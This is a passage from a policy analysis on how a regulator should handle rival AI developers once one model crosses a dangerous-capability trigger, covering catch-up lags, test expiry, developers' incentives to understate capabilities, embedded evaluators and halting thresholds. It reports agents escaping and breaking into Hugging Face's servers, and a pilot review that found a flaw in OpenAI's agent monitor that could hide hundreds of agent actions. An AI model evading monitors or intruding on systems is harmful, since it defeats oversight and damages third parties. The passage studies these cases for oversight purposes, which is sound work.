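| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 | none by mid-June 2026 |
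| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 8.0 | none by mid-June 2026 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | none by mid-June 2026 |

Anthropic took six months to follow OpenAI past 150 on Epoch AI's index but reached 155 on the same day as OpenAI. Small differences in score can change these lags considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November 2025, and another 0.4 points would have cut Anthropic's first lag to 3.6 months. Another edition of the index gives Muse Spark 155.1 instead of 154.6, which would put Meta past 155 in April. A regulator should expect the same problem with real triggers, since one model may narrowly miss a trigger and the next may cross it easily.

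Amodei's estimate is similar. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he put the usual gap between US developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" for that reason. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

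According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 index points. The best score in Epoch's table rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes six months, so "four to six months" is a safer summary than four. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate scores by tuning models to particular benchmarks. If followers do this more than leaders, the true lags are longer.

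The lags in cyber tests are about the same. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on AISI's short tasks, and Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on the short tasks, but did worse on the network than a model almost seven months older.

Developers' announcements are a poorer measure because developers set different thresholds. In biology, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in July. In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks later, reached only the alert threshold. The short intervals suggest that the companies were close in capability, but most of these findings were precautionary, and a more cautious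 company with the same model would have announced a crossing sooner.

A developer can follow quickly even when know-how hasn't spread. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which later finished the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview. The release came too soon for OpenAI to have trained the model in response to Anthropic's announcement. The two companies had probably been approaching the ability independently, and keeping Anthropic's result secret would not have delayed OpenAI's.

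### How know-how reaches a rival

A rival that hears of a crossing learns at least that the ability is possible. This helps because research teams spend much of their time on ideas that don't work. Once developer B knows that developer A's model can break into a well-defended network, B can put more staff and chips into the problem with less fear of wasting them.

The best-known example began in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1. OpenAI announced that the approach worked, but hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI gives an updated R1 from May 2025 a score of 142.2, roughly level with o1, whose full version had come out less than six months earlier. DeepSeek may already have been working on similar ideas, so nobody can say how much time the announcement saved it.

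Published methods save a rival more work. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for V3, and the true share may be lower because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek in turn published its method for training R1, so other companies no longer had to work one out themselves.

Staff who change jobs can bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. Meta set up a new laboratory in mid-2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, reached 154.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's best model four months earlier. The recruits probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips, and the index doesn't show how much each contributed. Companies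 can also learn from candidates who turn them down. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Candidates could talk about technical plans too.

A rival can distill the leading model without inside knowledge by sending it thousands of problems and training its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models without permission, but an accusation by a competitor is weak evidence. If A's model refuses to help with hacking, a rival can't easily collect hacking examples from it, but could still collect ordinary programming work, which may improve related skills in the rival's model.

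A company that steals A's weights, the learned values of a model's parameters, gets the whole model at once without a training run, so halting its runs won't prevent it from having the ability. The clearest public case was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online for anyone to download, shortly after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against both theft and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News.

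If developer A and the regulator kept the crossing secret, rivals wouldn't learn from it that the ability was possible, and A could withhold any methods it hadn't yet published. If A also kept the model from customers, nobody outside could train on its outputs. But rivals could still use published methods or reach the ability by themselves, employees who knew about the crossing could still leave, and someone could still steal the weights.

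Halting other developers makes secrecy difficult. Under coordinated pausing, rivals are notified of the failed test, so they learn from the order to stop that the ability exists. The regulator could limit what they learn by naming the trigger and the test but not A's methods. It could also ask all developers to take the same tests at regular intervals, so that a request after A's crossing would reveal less.

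### Reasons to expect slower spread

Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume, because some efficiency gains belong to individual developers. They compared two small models that just passed a low score on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 came from the start of their data, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B needed only a fiftieth of the compute. Methods specific to the developers added 0.8 in log-odds and progress shared across the industry added 0.7, so about half of the saving was not available to everyone.

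The regression doesn't measure how long a company can keep an advantage, because it gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to estimate how these effects changed over time. A method that gave one company a large lead for six months and then spread to everyone would be hard to distinguish from a smaller advantage that lasted throughout.

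The compute needed for research could also slow followers down. Barnett estimated how much compute the original experiments behind each innovation used. Excluding those that needed almost none, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips.

Those amounts might exclude a university, but they would hardly constrain B, C, D or E, whose planned runs are each about a thousand times larger. Many useful ideas have also needed little compute. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips.

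Barnett's figures could be too low for frontier research because they leave out failed experiments, work done only inside closed companies, and later tests at larger scale. They could also be too high, because researchers with less hardware would have found ways to use less. He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down. They argued that the ability to design the weapons could therefore partly disappear if a generation of designers left without training successors. Even a good set of plans leaves much to do. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave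 the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviets tested their copy in 1949, though much of the delay came from having to produce the plutonium.

Training a frontier model takes judgement that no paper contains, such as when to restart a failing run or which training problems to discard. This is a good reason to doubt that another developer can repeat the result from a published description. It is a much weaker reason for doubt if the developer can copy the files, because stolen weights work as well for the thief as for the owner, and running them takes ordinary engineering skill.

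Measured lags may also depend on having a leader to follow. Mowshowitz (on the blog thezvi) thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if judged by whether Chinese developers would push the frontier far themselves. If A and the other leaders stopped, followers would have fewer new methods and outputs to copy, so they might slow down after catching up. That slowdown would not help with a trigger A has already crossed, because followers only have to reach a level already shown to be possible.

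### From a gap in compute to a gap in months

The efficiency spread of 0.63 factors of ten makes it possible to estimate how soon a rival might follow. Take five finished runs with equal training compute, and suppose that A's model turned out best and only just crossed the trigger. If the runs' efficiencies follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the second best is 0.50 above it. The gap is 0.67 standard deviations, so the second-best developer is behind by

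0.67 × 0.63 = 0.42 factors of ten, or about 2.6 times in effective compute

Now suppose that developers use five times as much training compute each year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Barnett cites the second figure as the current estimate. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 factors of ten, and the time needed to close the gap is

0.42 ÷ 1.18 = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months

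Under the same assumptions, the third developer reaches the trigger after 7.5 months, the fourth after 11 and the last after 15. OpenAI's rivals followed GPT-5 past 150 points after 3.4, 6, 8, 8 and 8.4 months. The first few lags are close to the calculated ones, although the real companies had different amounts of compute. The later companies passed 150 points sooner than calculated.

Epoch's index implies somewhat slower growth in effective compute than the assumed 15-fold a year. Its scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the recent pace of 16 points a year implies growth of between 11- and 12-fold a year. That would lengthen the first gap to 4.8 months.

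A single figure greatly understates the uncertainty in the yearly efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 averages about 2.1 times a year. The regression in the Mertens study gives very different rates depending on which models it includes. Its first and last release periods are about 1.6 years apart. Using that interval, its estimates of shared progress convert to the following yearly rates, shown with the time the second-best developer would need to close the gap.

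| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Mertens, all models from major developers | 5.5 months | 24 months |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach, average from 2012 to 2023 | 4.9 months | 16 months |
| 3 times | Figure cited by Barnett | 4.3 months | 11 months |
| 3.5 times | Mertens, all 809 models | 4.1 months | 9 months |
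| 11 times | Mertens, largest models from major developers | 2.9 months | 5 months |

The lowest rate isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress, and the highest comes from only 61 models and has a very wide margin of error. But at any of these rates, the gap closes within three to six months if compute keeps growing. The dispute over efficiency matters far more when compute can't grow, because efficiency gains are then the only way to catch up. In that case, catching up takes between five months and two years, depending on the rate.

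A regulator that caps the size of training runs would therefore need a better estimate of efficiency growth than one that doesn't. It also should not assume that progress stops during a halt. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research while it delayed its next model, and UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for part of the lost time.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimates, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If B improved at twice the assumed rate, it would close the gap in about two months. But the estimate covers only one company and the kind of task on which progress is easiest to measure.

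The 4.3 months is an average over cases where the best model is far ahead and cases where it is hardly ahead at all. In roughly four cases out of ten, the gap would be about half the average or less. The gap also depends on the efficiency spread. With the narrow spread of 0.2, the second developer would be only 1.4 times behind and would catch up in about six weeks.

### How long a negative finding lasts

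The same growth rate can be added to the formula for B's chance of crossing. If B hasn't been tested and A only just crossed, the chance for a successor to B's model rises with the time until B finishes it:

| B finishes its model | Same compute as A, s = 0.63 | Same compute as A, s = 0.2 | A tenth of A's compute, s = 0.63 | A tenth of A's compute, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.02% |
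| In 4 months | 67% | 92% | 25% | 2% |
| In 8 months | 81% | 99.7% | 40% | 22% |
| In 12 months | 91% | over 99.9% | 58% | 73% |

The columns show B's compute today, and the calculation assumes that B's compute grows fivefold and efficiency improves threefold each year. If efficiency varies little between developers, one with a tenth of A's compute at first seems likely to be below the trigger. A year later, its new model is more likely than not to be above the trigger under either assumed spread in efficiency. Clearing developers because they are small is therefore reasonable only for a limited time.

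A negative test of B's model is useful, but it becomes less so over time. Suppose B used the same compute as A and a perfect test shows that its model is below the trigger. With the wide spread, a successor has a 10% chance of being above the trigger after about five weeks, 25% after three months and 50% after six months. With the narrow spread, it reaches the same chances after 11 days, four weeks and two months, because B's model is then probably only just below the trigger.

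These times assume that B's efficiency relative to A stays the same. If the negative result was partly bad luck with one model, B's next model will probably do better, and the chance that B has crossed the trigger rises faster. Imperfect tests also shorten the times, since a model that tested below the trigger may already be above it.

The regulator can allow a longer period if the test shows how far below the trigger B's model is. Partial progress on an attack, or tests of A's older checkpoints, might give an estimate of this gap. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a model with half the effective compute needed to reach the trigger is about three months from it, a model with a third is about five months from it, and a model with a tenth is about ten. With the fastest efficiency rate in the earlier table, these times fall to about two, three and seven months.

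A finding of "below the trigger" should therefore have an expiry date, set from the measured margin and a deliberately fast growth rate, and early enough to leave time for the next test. It should also name the version of the model, and the tools and access that testers gave it. Some events should end the finding before its date:

- B doubles the training compute of the model, or completes a major stage of post-training.
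- B gives the model new tools, or much more time to work on each problem.
- Someone publishes, leaks or steals the method behind A's crossing.
- Another developer with similar or less compute crosses the same trigger.

If B keeps using a model without changing it, the finding can stay valid longer, but not indefinitely. Outsiders may develop better prompts or a better harness, so a model that failed the test in March could pass it in September with the same weights.

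## How far to trust a developer's own report

Most of the evidence that would narrow the regulator's estimate, including benchmark scores, training logs and post-training plans, has to come from B. But A's crossing has given B a reason to understate its model's capabilities. If B reports that its model is above the trigger, the regulator will stop the run, whereas reporting that the model falls short may allow B to continue while a competitor is paused.

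### What each developer gains from its answer

How strong that temptation is depends on which developers the regulator halts. Suppose a three-month halt costs a developer 3 units in idle chips and delayed products, plus 1 unit in customers lost to each rival that keeps running. Each of those rivals gains the unit that the halted developer loses to it.

| Rule | Cost to A of reporting its own crossing | Cost to B of reporting "above" instead of "below" |
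|---|---|---|
| The regulator halts only developers that report a crossing | 7 | 7 |
| The regulator halts all five, but releases any rival that reports "below" | 3 to 7 | 7 |
| The regulator halts all five, whatever the rivals report | 3 | 0 |

If only A stops, it loses 3 units directly and 4 to its rivals. If all five stop, A loses only the 3, because no rival can take its customers. Halting every run of similar size therefore reduces what A loses by reporting honestly. But each rival then loses 3 units over a result it had no part in, so all four would prefer A's testers to set a high bar for finding that its model crossed the trigger.

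Under the first rule, B gains 1 unit by reporting "below", because it picks up some of A's customers. If it reports "above", it loses 3 units directly and 3 more to C, D and E. The second rule gives B just as strong an incentive to understate its capabilities. That incentive disappears only if B's own report can't restart its run.

Some developers have the opposite motive, to overstate their capabilities. Alaga and Schuett note that a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold back competitors. High capability also attracts customers and investors. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

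These motives don't cancel out, because B can tell investors that its model is a superb programmer and tell the regulator that the model can't break into networks. Both claims might be true, but the skills are related, so the regulator should read B's sales material alongside its safety report.

### Understating without lying

B's report could mislead without being false if its testers put little effort into elicitation and then reported that the model failed. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who test their own models can keep them below a threshold "intentionally or not". In 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that companies without hard constraints could easily use "motivated reasoning" to cut tests short and stay in the race.

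An accurate report can also be out of date if the model has since changed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A month's delay may not matter for a finished model, but B's model could change a great deal in a month of reinforcement learning. Even outside testers can examine the wrong version. The GPT-4 they tested in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released.

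A developer has more discretion over how it defines the terms of a trigger. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. A developer that tests only for full automation would report "below" throughout that speedup. In the example, B could decide that a network is "well defended" only if a security team watches it around the clock.

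B could also publish the tests its model failed and omit those it passed, or publish scores without enough detail to interpret them. Epoch AI finds that outsiders lack the information to tell what the measured performance means in biological evaluations other than benchmarks. A developer can make a model score below its real ability, so even a well-run outside test depends on what the developer provides.

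### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a partial answer to selective publication. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that if sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

Suppose five developers know that their models have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of being dangerous, and each can prove its figure. If all of them stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 50%, for each. The developers at 10% and 30% look safer if they prove their figures, so they do. The remaining three average 70%, so the developer at 50% now benefits from proving its figure too. That leaves two with an average of 80%, and the developer at 70% does the same. The developer at 90% has nothing to gain from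 proving its figure, but the regulator can now infer from its silence that its model is the most dangerous.

This fails if nobody can check the claims. The developer at 90% would simply claim 10%, and the regulator would learn nothing from anyone.

It also fails if the regulator can't tell whether a silent developer knows the answer. Ronald Dye made this point about company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Investors can't tell a manager who has no news from one who is hiding bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has none.

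In a hypothetical group of 100 models, half are dangerous. Developers that test their models and find them safe publish the results, while those with dangerous models publish nothing. If every developer has tested, all the models without published results are dangerous. If 40% of developers haven't tested, 20 safe models lack published results along with the 50 dangerous ones, so a model without them has a 71% chance of being dangerous. If 80% haven't tested, the chance falls to 56%, only slightly above the initial 50%.

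An AI developer can put off a test and then use the missing result as an excuse. A rule that requires the same tests at fixed points in training removes that excuse, because a missing result would break the rule.

Two of the argument's other conditions are doubtful for AI. The first is that disclosure does the developer little harm, but the training logs that would prove B's case could also reveal its methods to competitors. The second is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Proof that B's model is weak would please the regulator but alarm B's investors, so B might stay silent even when its model is safe.

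### Putting a number on the discount

Suppose the regulator gives B's model a 50% chance of being above the trigger, and B then reports that it is below. The regulator assumes that a developer with a dangerous model reports "below" 60% of the time and that one with a safe model does so 95% of the time. The chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

Suppose an outside team tests the model instead. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A clean result is therefore 20% likely if the model is dangerous and 95% likely if it is safe, so it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 17%.

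B's own test may be as good as the outside team's. If it also catches 80% of dangerous models, but developers withhold half of the bad results they find, B will report "below" for a dangerous model in 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% of cases. The difference between 39% and 17% then comes entirely from withheld results. The table varies the share of bad results that developers withhold. Its last column starts from 71%, the estimate for B if A crossed by half a factor of ten and efficiency varies widely.

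| Bad results withheld | Chance after "below", from 50% | Chance after "below", from 71% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 34% |
| One in ten | 23% | 42% |
| Half | 39% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 49% | 70% |

Nobody has measured how often developers withhold results, but A's crossing probably makes B more likely to do so, because B then has more to gain. The regulator should therefore look for results that B reported before the crossing. These may be better evidence than slightly newer results produced after B heard about A, provided B hasn't changed the model much.

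A report of "above" is much more informative on the same assumptions, because developers with safe models make it only 5% of the time. It raises the chance from 50% to 89%. Developers that want a pause would weaken this evidence if they reported "above" for safe models. If 20% of developers with safe models did so, the report would raise the chance only to 67%.

If B reports "below" and the outside test is also clean, the chance falls to 12%. This assumes that the two results are independent, which is doubtful if both teams use the same tasks and tools.

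### Reports that fell short

The documented cases at frontier developers involve weak evidence, unnoticed gaps and late notification. None of them proves that a company knowingly reported a dangerous model as safe.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report is the most detailed. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but a regulator with only the report would have had little reason to believe it.

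A company can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in one of its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The gap didn't change what the models could do, but the report also showed a problem with measuring capability. Models now scored so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that those tests could no longer show further gains.

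AI companies have often disclosed incidents late. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report, states that companies have disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months after the event, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. These incidents are also evidence about capability. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers through a previously unknown flaw. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified the models only as a combination including GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". From that description, a regulator would have learned that an unreleased model had taken part in a real intrusion, but not which one.

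Legal powers may not produce quick answers either. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI replied that it made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, and it has published a technical report and an independent one.

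The best precedent for deliberate deception comes from the car industry. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions while driving the cars. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted the truth after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

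The researchers could catch Volkswagen because anyone can drive a Volkswagen. Nobody outside B can use B's unfinished model unless B lets them in.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer permanently let in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express). Altman promised that OpenAI would let them in too.

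OpenAI had already run a small trial that summer. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher for three weeks to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions by an agent. But the public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

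The two companies have since kept the promise to different degrees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six researchers, for four months |
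| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developer's controls |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence shown for them |

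OpenAI's other three agreements are also narrow. METR will study misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

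For the regulator, the scope of these assessments is a bigger limitation than the missing Slack messages. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so none is designed to find out whether a model has reached a capability trigger. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The regulator would most want to know about those models after A's crossing.

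METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what the regulator needs. If evaluators with that kind of access reduced the share of withheld results from half to one in ten, a report of "below" would lower the chance that B's model has crossed the trigger to 23% instead of 39%.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about them. An evaluator with records from a similar exercise before the crossing could tell the regulator how close B's models had been to A's at a time when B had less reason to understate their capabilities.

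Evaluators have their own incentives, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator will tend to prefer one that finds little. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Anthropic paying. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties beyond payment for the evaluation.

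Evaluators can get independent funding. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers can also influence what the public hears by controlling what evaluators publish. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the narrower reviews it carries out for the company, so outsiders might see only the favourable ones.

### Audits, whistleblowers and penalties

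A law could require audits instead of leaving the terms to each company. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The 15-day deadline would be a clear improvement on weeks or months. Six months between risk reports is too long, though, because a finding that B is below the trigger can go out of date sooner.

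thezvi doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and kept another as its real policy.

Auditors can make gaming harder. Alaga and Schuett suggest testing models on private data and keeping some of the method secret, so developers can't prepare for the test. They also suggest taking a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. The company that runs the computers can then confirm that B is using the same model the auditors tested.

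Employees may know about a bad result that auditors never see. Suppose 20 people at B know that its model crossed the trigger, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one tells the regulator falls to 18%.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that former colleagues there were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni was one of three safety staff the company dismissed in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Balesni and Tomek Korbak, another of the three, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals,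 a clear legal right to contact the regulator would help employees who don't know what they may share. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protection could win large majorities in both parties.

To deter a developer from understating its model's capabilities, the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed what the developer gains. If falsely reporting "below" saves B $5 billion and the regulator has an 80% chance of discovering it, the fine must exceed $6.25 billion. With a 20% chance, it must exceed $25 billion. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and buy back cars.

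Ordinary consumer law provides for far smaller penalties. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000. The court may count them differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. Alaga and Schuett recommend penalties tied to revenue, because a developer could otherwise break its commitment to pause and treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

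## How much evidence should be needed to halt an untested run

Even with honest reports and good tests, the regulator can only estimate the probability that B's model is above the trigger. It has to decide how high that probability must be before it stops the run.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a run is above the trigger, and H the cost of a false alarm. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm if the regulator leaves a dangerous run alone instead of halting it. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, because it is a mistake only if the run is safe. Leaving the run alone has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

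p > H ÷ (H + M)

If failing to halt a dangerous run does 4 times as much harm as halting a safe one, the threshold for halting is a 1/5, or 20%, probability that the run is dangerous. If it does 20 times as much harm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Both ratios are illustrations. A 50% threshold makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful, so a regulator can have good reason to halt a run that is probably safe.

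The formula can also be used to infer from a decision how a regulator weighs the two errors. A regulator who refuses to halt a run with a 31% chance of being dangerous is acting as if a miss is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm (69 ÷ 31). People who disagree about a halt can use this to find out whether they disagree about how likely the model is to be dangerous or about how bad each error would be.

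Suppose H is the cost of a year's halt. The regulator could instead order a one-month hold so that testers can examine the run, at about a twelfth of the cost. If the hold prevents the same harm, the probability needed to justify stopping the run falls from 20% to about 2%, and from 4.8% to about 0.4%.

A hold prevents the harm only if the testers find the ability and the regulator then keeps the run stopped. Take the outside test from the previous section, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Counting one month's stop as 1 unit, a year's halt costs 12, and a miss at 4 times that costs 48. The expected costs are:

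- leaving the run alone: 48 × p
- holding it for a month, then halting it for the rest of the year only if it fails the test: 1.55 × (1 − p) + 9.6 × p
- halting it for a year whatever the test shows: 12 × (1 − p)

The 1.55 is one month plus a 5% chance of eleven more. The 9.6 is a fifth of 48, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models. The choice with the lowest expected loss depends on p as follows.

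| Cost of a miss compared with a year's halt | Leave alone | Hold and test | Halt for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | below 4% | 4% to 52% | above 52% |
| 20 times | below 0.8% | 0.8% to 18% | above 18% |

A run with a tenth of A's compute had a 13% chance of crossing the trigger if efficiency varies widely, which is enough to warrant a hold at either ratio. B had a 71% chance if A crossed comfortably. A clean result from this test would lower that only to 34%, still above the 20% bar, so it wouldn't be enough to release B. With a more sensitive test, or a second independent one, holding B and testing it could become the better choice.

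### What the rule leaves out

There are no agreed values for H and M. If one adviser thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 200 times as bad, their bars for halting the run are 33% and 0.5%. The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm harms B's staff, investors and customers, while the victims of a miss may never have heard of B.

If someone steals B's weights while the regulator is gathering evidence, no later order will get every copy back, whereas B can restart a stopped run from a checkpoint. This is a reason to halt the run before gathering more evidence when better evidence is only weeks away. But false alarms can do permanent damage too, because a small developer might run out of money or lose its best researchers during a year's halt.

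The rule also considers one run at a time. Halting B prevents less harm if criminals already have an equally capable model, and B loses less if its rivals have to stop too. Testing capacity is also limited. With the wide spread in efficiency, a run with 1% of A's compute has about a 1.2% chance of crossing the trigger. At the higher cost ratio in the table, the regulator would hold a hundred such runs to catch about one dangerous model. Testers could not examine a hundred models in a month, so the holds would lengthen and the low bar would no longer apply.

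A halt may also create new risks. McGarity describes in *MTBE* how oil companies replaced the lead in petrol with an additive called MTBE, which reduced smog but by the end of the 1990s had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. This doesn't show that lead should have stayed in petrol, but a regulator should ask what a halted developer and its customers will do next. B might use its idle chips to train an older model further in hacking, or its customers might move to a less careful company.

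### Four possible standards

A law could avoid case-by-case arguments over H and M by fixing a standard of evidence in advance. It would also have to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is missing.

The most demanding standard would require a regulator to prove that each run is dangerous before halting it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes researcher Luca Righetti's view that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous. He wants tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help. The best argument for this standard is that no developer would lose months of work because of what another company's model did. The main objection is that such proof could take months to gather. It can't exist yet for C, D and E, because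 their models are unfinished.

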